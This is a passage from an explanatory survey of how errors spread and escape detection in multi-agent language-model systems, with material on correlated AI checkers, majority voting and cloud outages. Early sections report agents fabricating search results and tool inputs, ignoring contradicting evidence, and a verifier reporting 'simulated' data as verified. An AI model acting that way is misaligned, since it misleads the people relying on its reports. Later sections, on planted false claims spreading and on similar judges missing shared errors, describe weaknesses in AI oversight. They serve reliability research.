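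Errors usually entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run in the 88 runs from the larger collection. Most commonly, in 42% of all failed runs, an agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision. In another 26%, an agent asserted something it had no basis for, such as the result of a search it never made, or gave a tool a made-up input. Agents misread or dropped an observation in 11%. In the larger collection, a fabricated fact typically reached the failing output after five steps, while a misread observation took eight or nine.

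In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the log before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

A problem was flagged in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false assumption behind it. Wang and colleagues judge that going back to the agent's state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restart would have repeated it.

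These numbers suggest that agents often build on an error when they could correct it, but they do not measure how often agents recover, because the sample contains only failed runs and the method records only uncorrected errors that affected the outcome. The same study does contain signs of recovery. Human annotators had already marked a decisive mistake in each run of the larger collection, and in 11 runs Claude placed the origin later than they had. In most of those 11, the step the annotators had marked was a real error, but the agents later fixed it.

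People did not check a sample of Claude's annotations either. Claude chose a step within one step of the human label in 52 of the 88 runs. There was no reason to expect exact agreement, because the human annotators looked for the step whose correction would have saved the run, and an error can enter before that step.

The program surrounding the agents produced some of the wrong answers. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter at the model supplier blocked a request and stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labels attribute 21 of these failures to an agent other than the coordinator. Wang and colleagues found the crashes by searching the raw logs for the error message, so this result does not depend on Claude's judgment.

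A larger study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), classified failures by how they appeared. According to Xie and colleagues, it covered more than 1,600 logs and distinguished 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and failures to verify the result. Such a classification shows what goes wrong most often, but one label can cover several causes. Using these categories, Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 of their runs. The underlying error was a wrong decision in 16, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handoff in six, a misread observation in four and a defective task description in two. A verifier that traced every fact to a source could catch many of the fabrications but still approve a well-sourced answer to the wrong question.

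### Team structure and the figure of 17.2

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way agents are organised affects how errors build up in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a decentralised team, agents discuss their answers. In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out the work and checks it. A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its agents can also talk directly to each other. The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, with the same tools and instructions and matched computing budgets.

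Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, where a single agent counts as 1. These figures estimate, from the amount of text in the agents' logs, how much extra work their failures to coordinate caused, not how many more mistakes they made. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents.

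The average success rates show how small the differences were:

| | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Amplification of extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent team | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised team | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised team | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid team | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Independent teams did worst, but the other three did about as well as a single agent. The amplification figure also did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, such as efficiency.

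There is better evidence that cross-checking helps. Teams in which agents checked one another's work, or a coordinator checked it, made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams of agents working independently made 4.6% more. Yet the checking teams did not complete noticeably more tasks on average, because the benefit depended heavily on the task. Centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than single agents on financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel. They scored 50.3% lower on a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the previous one and messages between agents used up much of a fixed budget. A centralised team also took almost four times as many turns as a single agent. Under a deadline, those extra turns leave less spare time unless the agents can work in parallel.

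### How agents adopt a planted error

A coordinator that checks other agents' work can stop their errors, but it is also well placed to spread its own. Xie and colleagues measured this by planting a false claim in teams of three or four agents, using six common frameworks (software kits for connecting agents). In two of the frameworks, a coordinator sat between the workers. When the researchers planted the claim with the coordinator, all the agents adopted it. When they planted it with a worker, the adoption rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

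In the main spread experiment, the researchers planted a claim in the first agent's standing instructions. It was a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source, much like the one in the imaginary company above. By the end, every agent had adopted it in five of the six frameworks, and an average of 89.2% had in the sixth. The claim spread even in teams that included an agent to review the work.

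The position of the claim probably explains much of this result. Developers train language models to follow their standing instructions, so an agent that accepts a false statement there is doing roughly what its makers intended. In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message. It almost never reached the final product, although in one combination of framework and task it did so 46.7% of the time. When they presented the claim as company policy, the rate was mostly between 85% and 100% in five frameworks, and between about 32% and 52% in the sixth. An accidental error is more likely to resemble the bare claim, unless it appears in a document that other agents treat as authoritative, such as the imaginary company's requirements document.

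The researchers also fitted a mathematical model of the spread. If an agent reads messages from n others that have adopted the claim, and each has a chance β of passing it on, the agent's chance of adopting it in the next round is

1 − (1 − β)ⁿ

For five agents that all read one another, the best fit was β = 0.37, which means an agent has a 37% chance of copying a message it sees from one source, 75% from three, and 84% from four. An agent may treat three matching messages as independent support even when all three repeat one original mistake. But this value comes from a test with a meaningless codeword, so it measures how readily the agents copied text and is weak evidence of how readily they accept a false claim.

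Xie and colleagues derive a warning test from this model. An error tends to grow early on if βρ is greater than δ, the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. The spectral radius of the network, ρ, measures how densely the agents are connected in loops. For five agents that all read one another, ρ is 4, so βρ is 1.48, far above the fitted δ of 0.025. In a one-way chain, ρ is zero because no message comes back, so the test predicts no early growth. The researchers call the test a heuristic, and it cannot show that a chain is safe, since the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain experiment.

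In the same study, when a correction came at step 2, 4 or 6 of the workflow, the agents had already produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 rounds of output containing the error, respectively. This supports the idea that a late correction has more to undo. It does not show that agents resist a late correction more strongly, because the measure counts only the output produced before the correction arrived.

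Detecting an error is of little use if nothing stops it from spreading. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradicted claims back for correction. The full filter kept a planted error out of the final product in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how strictly they set it. With detection on but blocking off, the success rate fell to 3.1%, close to the 2.2% with no filter.

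With the filter on, each usable result took between 150 and 218 seconds on average, depending on the setting. When the agents reviewed their own output instead, a usable result took 92 seconds, but only 32% of runs escaped the error. A team with three minutes to spare would have time for the filter's fastest setting but not its strictest.

### Correcting an error that has already changed

A team that cannot wait for a check may let the work continue and correct it afterwards, but the work may have changed by the time the correction arrives. Suppose a purchasing agent orders 1,100 units when it should order 1,000. A checker sees the order and replies, "Reduce it by 100." Before the reply arrives, the purchasing agent notices the mistake and changes the order to 1,000. It then follows the checker's reply, which was correct for the original order, and reduces the revised order to 900.

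Control engineers study repeated corrections of this sort with equations such as

x(t+1) = x(t) − g·x(t−d)

x(t) is the error at step t, and the delay d is how many steps old the corrector's information is. The strength g is the share of the observed error that each correction removes.

With no delay, each correction subtracts g times the current error, which multiplies the error by 1 − g. If g is 0.5, the error halves each time. If g is 1.2, an error of 100 becomes −20, then 4, then −0.8. Each correction overshoots, but the error still shrinks toward zero. If g is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the error before it, so the error grows.

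A delay of one step lowers the limit on g to 1. Suppose g is 0.5 and the error has been 100 for some time. The first correction removes 50 and leaves 50. The second still uses the old reading of 100, so it removes another 50 and leaves 0. The third uses the reading of 50 and takes the error to −25. The next values are −25, −12.5, 0 and 6.25, so the error swings back and forth but shrinks.

With the same delay and g at 1.2, a strength that worked well with no delay, the error goes from 100 to −20, −140, −116, 52 and 191. When g is exactly 1, the corrector subtracts the full error it saw one step earlier, but it never eliminates the error. The error runs through 100, 0, −100, −100, 0, 100 and 100, and then repeats.

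With a delay of two steps, the limit falls to about 0.618. In the next table, g stays at 0.8 and only the delay changes. In each case the error was 100 before the corrections began.

| Step | No delay (limit 2) | Delay of one (limit 1) | Delay of two (limit 0.618) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | −60 | −60 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −76 | −140 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −28 | −156 |
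| 5 | 0.0 | 33 | −108 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 55 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 29 | 129 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −15 | 215 |

The first correction gives the same result in all three cases, so a team that tested only one round would see no difference. The general limit is 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), where d is the delay in steps, the angle is in radians, and the limit applies to the fraction of the observed error that each correction removes. At a delay of five steps it is about 0.285, so each correction can safely remove only about a quarter of the observed error.

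Gentle corrections take longer to work, which is a problem under a deadline. A team that sees an error persist may correct harder and push g over the limit. Adding checkers can have the same effect. If three checkers each see the same old error and each ask for 40% of it to be removed, their requests add up to a g of 1.2.

The equation applies to quantities, such as an order or a budget, and assumes that the corrector asks for an increase or decrease rather than stating the right number. If the checker had written "The order should be 1,000," the purchasing agent could have followed the message late without harm, as long as 1,000 was still correct. The danger of overshooting is therefore greatest when agents repeatedly adjust a number up or down. When the error is a false fact, the more obvious problem with a late correction is that other agents have already acted on the false fact.

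### Testing the equation on language models

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, applies an equation of this kind to a group of agents. In the model, each agent's error moves towards those of the agents it talks to, while a delayed correction pulls it towards the truth. If the agents influence one another equally in both directions, the whole network reduces to a set of separate equations:

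x(t+1) = a·x(t) − g·x(t−d)

The equation in the previous section is the case a = 1. When a is positive but smaller, talking to reliable agents already reduces the error, so the correction can be stronger. If a is 0.5, the limit on its strength at a delay of two rises from 0.618 to about 0.78. But if the agents' messages to one another are also two steps late, the pull from those messages adds to the correction's strength, and the total has to stay below 0.618.

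Even below the limit, the group can settle at a steady error if some agents keep pushing a false value. In the model, a stronger correction makes this error smaller but also brings the group closer to the limit.

Itkin then tested whether language models would show the effect. In one experiment, groups of agents estimated the answers to eight numerical questions. A separate program, which knew the right answers, used the equation to calculate a correction that the agents had instructions to follow. With g at 0.5, the program used either the current error or the error from five steps earlier, a delay at which the limit for g is about 0.285. Each of six models completed 24 runs at each delay. When the program used the current error, the estimates swung to both sides of the right answer in none of the runs for five models and in 4% for the sixth. When it used the earlier error, they did so in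 58% of runs for one model and in at least 96% for the other five.

This large difference shows that language models can pass on a delayed correction accurately enough to reproduce the overshoot. But the program supplied the equation, and the agents were instructed to follow it. Itkin says the experiment does not show that ordinary fact-checking works this way, or that the swings would continue beyond the 22 states recorded in each run. The paper also corrects an earlier mistake in how the experiment numbered its delays.

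A larger experiment, closer to ordinary fact-checking, used 400 factual questions and groups of three agents that also received answers from four sources that were always wrong. A checker built on the same model as the agents gave feedback either immediately or five steps late. For each question, Itkin compared how much the share of wrong answers varied over time with immediate and delayed feedback. The results did not show whether the delay increased or reduced the variation, largely because the agents often declined to answer.

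Late feedback also did not clearly change how often the agents were right. On one set of 200 questions, 78.1% of the answers recorded in the second half of the runs were correct with immediate feedback and 79.1% with late feedback. On the other set, the figures were 59.8% and 61.2%. Both differences could be due to chance. The experiment had no condition without a checker, so it cannot show how much either immediate or late feedback helped. The right answer to each question stayed the same throughout, so feedback that was five steps old could still point the agents to it.

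## Why several AI checkers can miss the same error

In Itkin's larger experiment, the checker used the same language model as the agents whose answers it checked. Such a checker will often miss mistakes it would have made itself. Using a different model helps less than one might expect, because the two models can share several causes of error.

Suppose a company has one model draft payments to suppliers and a second model compare each draft with the contract. If both read last year's contract by mistake, both will accept last year's price. If their prompts (written instructions) mention only the amount and the supplier's name, neither model may check whether the company has already paid. Both models may also be adapted from the same general-purpose base model. Even models from unrelated companies can learn the same misconception, because their training data overlap. Buying the second model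 from a different vendor may avoid a shared base model, but both models could still read the old contract.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta-factor model. The model attributes a share β of each component's failures to a common cause and the rest to chance, according to *The Beta Factor Method*, a help page from the software vendor ReliaSoft. Rausand and Lundteigen write in their university lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, that the nuclear industry led the development of such methods, beginning with a reactor safety study in 1975.

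If each of n checkers misses a share q of errors, the chance that all of them miss the same error is approximately

βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

The first term covers the common cause, which makes every checker fail at once. The second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. If three checkers each miss 10% of errors and β is 0.3, the terms are 0.03 and 0.07³ (about 0.0003). Together the checkers miss about 3% of errors, roughly thirty times the 0.1% expected if their misses were independent. The badly scanned page described earlier caused half of each checker's misses, which corresponds to a β of 0.5.

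| Illustration: errors that every checker misses | Independent | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two checkers | 1% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Three checkers | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Five checkers | 0.001% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

With β at 0.3, a second checker helps a lot, a third adds little, and no number of checkers brings the figure below 3%. Two checkers with a β of 0.1 do better than any number with a β of 0.3. A team that already has two checkers may therefore gain more by making them less alike than by adding a third.

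The model assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group, as PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* points out, so it leaves out causes that affect only some of the checkers. Whether this matters depends on how the team combines the results. Suppose three checkers each miss 10 errors out of 100, and any two of them share 4 misses. In one case, all three miss the same 4 errors. In the other, each pair misses a different 4, and no error escapes all three. If one objection is enough to stop the work, 4 errors get through in the first case and none in the second. If the team follows the majority, 4 get through in the first case and 12 in the second. Comparing the checkers two at a time would not distinguish these cases.

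### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people separately write versions of the same program, and a voting program accepts the answer most versions give. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports new interest because language models have made programs cheap to write. The method's promised reliability depends on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

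Leveson, the engineer who later criticised both Perrow and the Berkeley group, tested that assumption with John Knight in 1984. In the experiment, described in their 1986 journal paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

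The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed on the same input. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases. In two of the cases, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180 degrees. About half of the faults in the experiment appeared in at least two programs, and every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Another possibility was that ordinary testing removes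 individual slips but leaves common misunderstandings.

The experiment covered one small application, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to others. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently, not that it never works. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. Even with the shared faults, two or more programs failed on only about one case in 800. The finding is a problem mainly for anyone who needs the far lower rate calculated by multiplying the programs' individual failure rates.

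### How alike are language models' mistakes?

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right. Researchers have to separate out this agreement to find out whether the models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. They used public results for 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, where each question had three wrong options, the models matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

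Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A customer who used one to check the other would have caught almost none of the errors on those questions, and could not have known this from the product names.

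Models with nothing else in common can still give the same wrong answer when it looks plausible, so comparing their agreement with random choice can overstate how similar they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates how often other models give the same wrong answer to each question, and compares a pair's agreement with that estimate. This is a better test of whether two models are unusually alike. But for someone relying on them as checkers, a shared mistake does the same harm whether it comes from the models or from the question.

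Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used all the questions, including those the models got right. Their measure, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would show. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would both be right on 81% and choose the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so their expected agreement is about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, the measure is 0.087 / 0.187, or about 0.46. Zero means no more agreement than independence predicts, and one means complete agreement. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects how sure the models are.

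Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models were more alike in this sense, even when they came from different developers. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones, and the judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. This is a problem for checking because a judge that shares a mistake will mark it as correct.

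### Measurements from 2026

Newer models are more accurate, but they still tend to fail on the same items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means they always err on the same items. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

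Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Three judges at 0.56 are worth about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same formula to nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 and gets 2.18. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. The formula measures how much statistical information the judges provide, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how accurate their majority vote will be.

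Choosing leading models from different suppliers made little difference in these tests. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07.

Wrong answer keys could explain part of this pattern. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, every judge that gets those items right will be marked wrong on them. For a judge with a recorded error rate of 8%, those items would make up more than a third of its apparent mistakes. That share grows as models improve, so wrong keys may also contribute to the finding that better models err more alike. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the reference answers at random, the correlation barely changed. But the test used ten open-weight judges that were wrong more than a third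 of the time, and that many real errors would tend to hide the effect.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models in a group were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. This is evidence from real data that comparing checkers two at a time can underestimate how often they all fail together, although 17 problems are too few for a precise estimate.

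Chen also gave models 79 science questions in two forms. With multiple-choice options, at least one model got each question right, but without the options, all the models failed on the same 10. Some of the multiple-choice successes were probably lucky guesses, so such tests may make shared failures look rarer than they would be in ordinary work. However, the models were answering questions from scratch, and finding a mistake in a finished answer can be easier, so these results don't show how often models would all miss the same mistake when checking an answer.

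### A promise of 3.4 errors per million

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for voting. They work at Lyzr, an AI vendor, and take their target of 3.4 errors per million from Six Sigma, a manufacturing standard. Their system breaks a job into small actions and has five inexpensive models perform each one. A program then groups matching answers and picks the answer with the largest group. If the vote is too close, the system adds voters, up to thirteen.

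If each voter is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, at least three of five will be wrong on 0.116% of actions. The paper claims 3.4 errors per million with thirteen voters, about 14,700 times fewer than with a single model. It presents this as a result from three business uses, but according to its appendix, the figures follow from the binomial formula used above for the helicopters. For thirteen voters, that formula gives about 1.0 per million.

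Patel and colleagues do consider what happens if errors are correlated. Their bound on the system's error rate is

(1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρ × (error rate of one voter)

The paper's formula is the beta-factor model with ρ in place of β. The paper reports a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. If each voter has a 5% error rate, the second term is 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.4%. That is 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the claimed rate of 3.4. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.42 for one model sampled repeatedly, which would give about 2.1%. Under the formula, the correlation must be below 0.0001 to achieve the claimed rate, though the paper says the system can tolerate a correlation of 0.99.

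A reduction from 5% to 0.4% would still be a large gain, and voting may well achieve it on small, clearly defined actions where models make different mistakes. But this depends on the correlation staying near 0.08, much lower than the figures for leading models in the studies above. Adding voters after a close vote doesn't solve this problem, because the vote won't be close if five models share a mistake. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the models share.

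Very low error rates are hard to confirm by testing. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that a system makes no more than 3.4 errors per million actions, someone would have to check about 880,000 actions and find no errors. Similarly, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failure rates are very low, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

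### When a different checker helps

Variety helps most when the checkers are about equally good. Chen compared repeated answers from one strong model with answers from a mixed group whose members had similar accuracy. With three answers on each side, the mixed group's accuracy was 2.7 percentage points higher on average. But when Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models of unequal quality, a majority vote scored lower on average than the group's best member, by about 2 points on an easier set of questions and 10 on a harder one, because two weak models can outvote a strong one.

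Hossain and colleagues found the same trade-off when they combined five open-weight judges with six leading ones. The mixed group was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for those three. On a second set, about the safety of responses, the leading models had a much smaller advantage, and the mixed group was right more often, 71.3% of the time compared with 68.0%.

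A majority vote can also fail when at least one model has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Averaging numerical estimates has a similar limit. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), pooling 15 small models left their shared bias almost unchanged in some comparisons. If their errors had been independent, pooling would have reduced it nearly fourfold.

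Instead of having the checkers vote, a team can let any one of them stop the work. This makes a weaker but different checker more useful, because the others can't outvote it when it finds something. It also produces more false alarms. If each of three independent checkers wrongly flags 5% of sound work, at least one will flag about 14% of it, and someone has to deal with those flags before the deadline.

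Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers look for causes that could disable several parts and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance differences between the parts. In the payments example, the company could give the second checker the supplier's confirmed order instead of the contract file. That checker could then catch the old price even if both checkers ran on the same model, as long as the order did not come from the same outdated file.

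Patel and colleagues report that running five models in parallel takes about 47% longer than running one, because the system has to wait for the slowest. At that rate, a 60-second check would take about 88 seconds, which is too long for a team that can spare only 20 extra seconds.

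## When the shared tool or cloud service fails

Two AI checkers that make different mistakes can still stop at the same time if both rely on the same cloud service, much as the helicopters at Desert One all relied on the aircraft that carried their fuel. Agents may reach their model through one company, log in through another and read their files from a third, and each agent needs all three. In November 2026, Microsoft 365, a package of email and office software, failed for almost a day. The tools that connect OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to it began returning errors, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. A company that had bought assistants from both suppliers as a precaution could have lost access to its email through both.

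In software, repeated requests can also turn a short fault into a long one, a problem the helicopters did not have. A program that gets no answer usually sends its request again within seconds, and so do all the other programs waiting for the same service.

### How retries multiply

Many network faults last only a moment, so programs reasonably retry failed requests. Retries cause trouble when several layers of software each make them. Suppose an agent's software requests a supplier's details from a purchasing tool, which queries a records service, which queries a database. Each of the three callers makes up to four attempts before giving up.

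If the database is down, the records service tries it four times and reports a failure to the tool. The tool then asks the records service again, which makes another four attempts. After the tool's fourth try, the database has received 16 requests. The agent's software now repeats the whole process three more times, so one original request has become

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

An agent that reads the final error message and decides to try again adds a fourth caller, which raises the maximum to 256.

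Retries add little traffic when failures are rare. If each request to the database fails with probability f, independently of the others, the average number of database requests for each original one is

(1 − f⁶⁴) / (1 − f)

This comes to 1.1 when 10% of requests fail, 2 when half fail, 10 when 90% fail, and 64 only when they all fail. A team watching its system on ordinary days will therefore see almost none of the extra load, which arrives when the database is least able to handle it.

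Letting only one of the three layers retry reduces the maximum number of requests from 64 to 4. But if half of all requests fail at random, one job in sixteen will fail on all four attempts. Programs can also wait longer after each failure and add a random pause so that they don't all retry at the same time, but these waits use up the spare time before a deadline.

### Why an overload can outlast its cause

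Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, gave the name "metastable failure" to an overload that continues after its trigger has gone. An ordinary overload ends when the extra demand ends, but in a metastable failure a shock pushes the system into a bad state and the system's own reaction keeps it there. Throughput stays low even though the shock is over (Haeberlen, 2025, *Modeling Metastability*).

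Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. If a client gets no answer within one second, it sends the request again, up to four attempts in total. The service cannot detect when a client has stopped waiting for an earlier copy, so it processes every copy in order.

The service, which can answer 100 requests a second, stops for ten seconds. By the fourth second, 80 new requests and 240 repeats are arriving every second, and by the end of the stop 2,720 requests are waiting. The service works normally when it restarts, but it has 27 seconds of work waiting, and every answer reaches a client that has already given up. Another 320 requests still arrive each second, so the queue grows by 220 a second. If clients had sent each request only once, 800 would have been waiting, and the service would have cleared that backlog in 40 seconds while also handling the 80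 new requests arriving each second.

| Illustration: new requests per second | Before the stop | After the ten-second stop |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | Normal | The queue eventually clears |
| 25 to 100 | Normal | The overload continues |
| Over 100 | Overloaded | Overloaded |

The threshold is 25 requests a second because four copies of each use the full capacity of 100. At 80 requests a second, the service cannot recover by itself from a ten-second stop, even though it normally has a fifth of its capacity to spare.

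The operators would have to empty the queue and also turn away everything above 100 requests a second. If they only emptied the queue, the 320 requests still arriving each second would push the wait past one second again in about half a second. With the limit in place, each accepted request would get its answer in time, the repeats would stop, and arrivals would fall back to 80 a second. This is a hard decision to make during an outage, because it means refusing customers while the service is technically working.

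Bronson and colleagues' examples were simplified versions of failures at Facebook. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures in depth, at organisations ranging from the largest cloud companies to small firms. Their study shows that the problem is not limited to Facebook, but it gives no reliable rate of such failures, because companies choose which incidents to describe in public.

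Brooker (2021) welcomed the original paper on his blog but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. Bronson and colleagues left open how to protect a system against metastable failures that nobody has seen yet. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) propose combining queueing theory with simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable. Engineers can do this for a service they control, but a company that rents its tools from several suppliers rarely knows the suppliers' capacity or retry rules.

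### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted thousands of websites and apps. They included Signal and Snapchat, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) describes a failure that involved conventional automation, not AI agents.

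The trouble began at 11:48 pm Pacific time in DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the network addresses of the machines behind it. One automated process, the Planner, regularly drew up new lists of addresses. Three others, the Enactors, put the lists into effect. AWS ran three of them in separate locations so that the work would continue if one failed. Two of them then interfered with each other:

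1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the list in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer lists, and a second Enactor applied the newest.
3. The first Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, replaced the newest list with its old one.
4. The second Enactor ran a clean-up that deleted very old lists, including the one that had just come back into use.

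DynamoDB's name now led to no address. The deletion also left the records in a state that prevented every Enactor from applying a new list, so engineers had to repair them by hand. The first Enactor's check had been correct when it ran but was out of date by the time the Enactor acted on it, much like the checker's late instruction to reduce an order by 100. This race could not have happened with a single Enactor, so the redundancy that protected AWS against one failure also made this one possible, as Perrow had warned.

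Engineers identified the DNS records as the source by 12:38 am. By 1:15 am they had repaired some of the internal tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored the addresses at 2:25 am, and customers could connect again by 2:40 am.

The return of DynamoDB set off a second overload in EC2, the service that rents virtual machines. A management program in EC2 keeps a lease, a kind of temporary registration, on every physical server, and a server without a lease cannot take new virtual machines. The program renews each lease every few minutes with a check that needs DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since 11:48 pm. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out, and each timeout added more work to the queue.

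AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the description of a metastable failure because the overload continued after the original fault was gone. The engineers had no established procedure for it. They tried several other remedies, then at 4:14 am began restricting incoming work and restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 am every server had a lease again.

By then, a backlog of network settings had built up, and new virtual machines were starting without working connections. Automatic health checks treated some healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service, which reduced capacity. Engineers switched off this automatic removal at 9:36 am, and EC2 returned to normal at 1:50 pm. The original fault had lasted about 2 hours and 37 minutes, and EC2 needed another 11 hours and 25 minutes to recover.

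The outage also limited customers' ability to respond. Some could not sign in to the AWS management console until 1:25 am, and customers could not open or view support cases until 2:40 am. The support centre moved to another region as designed, and it could bypass a system that held account information if that system failed to respond. But the system returned invalid data, which caused the support centre to lock out legitimate users. A fallback that starts only when a system fails to respond does not protect against invalid data.

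Amazon Connect, which companies use to run call centres, failed for several hours too. Callers heard busy tones or silence, and some call-centre staff could not sign in. A company whose AI agents hand difficult calls to people could have lost both the agents and the people if both depended on that region.

### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the Microsoft 365 outage to a defect in the gateway servers that connect users to the Exchange Online email service. The defect made a server stop responding under heavy load. A software change had introduced it in July, but it did no visible harm for more than three months. Microsoft's load tests had used different traffic and less powerful machines.

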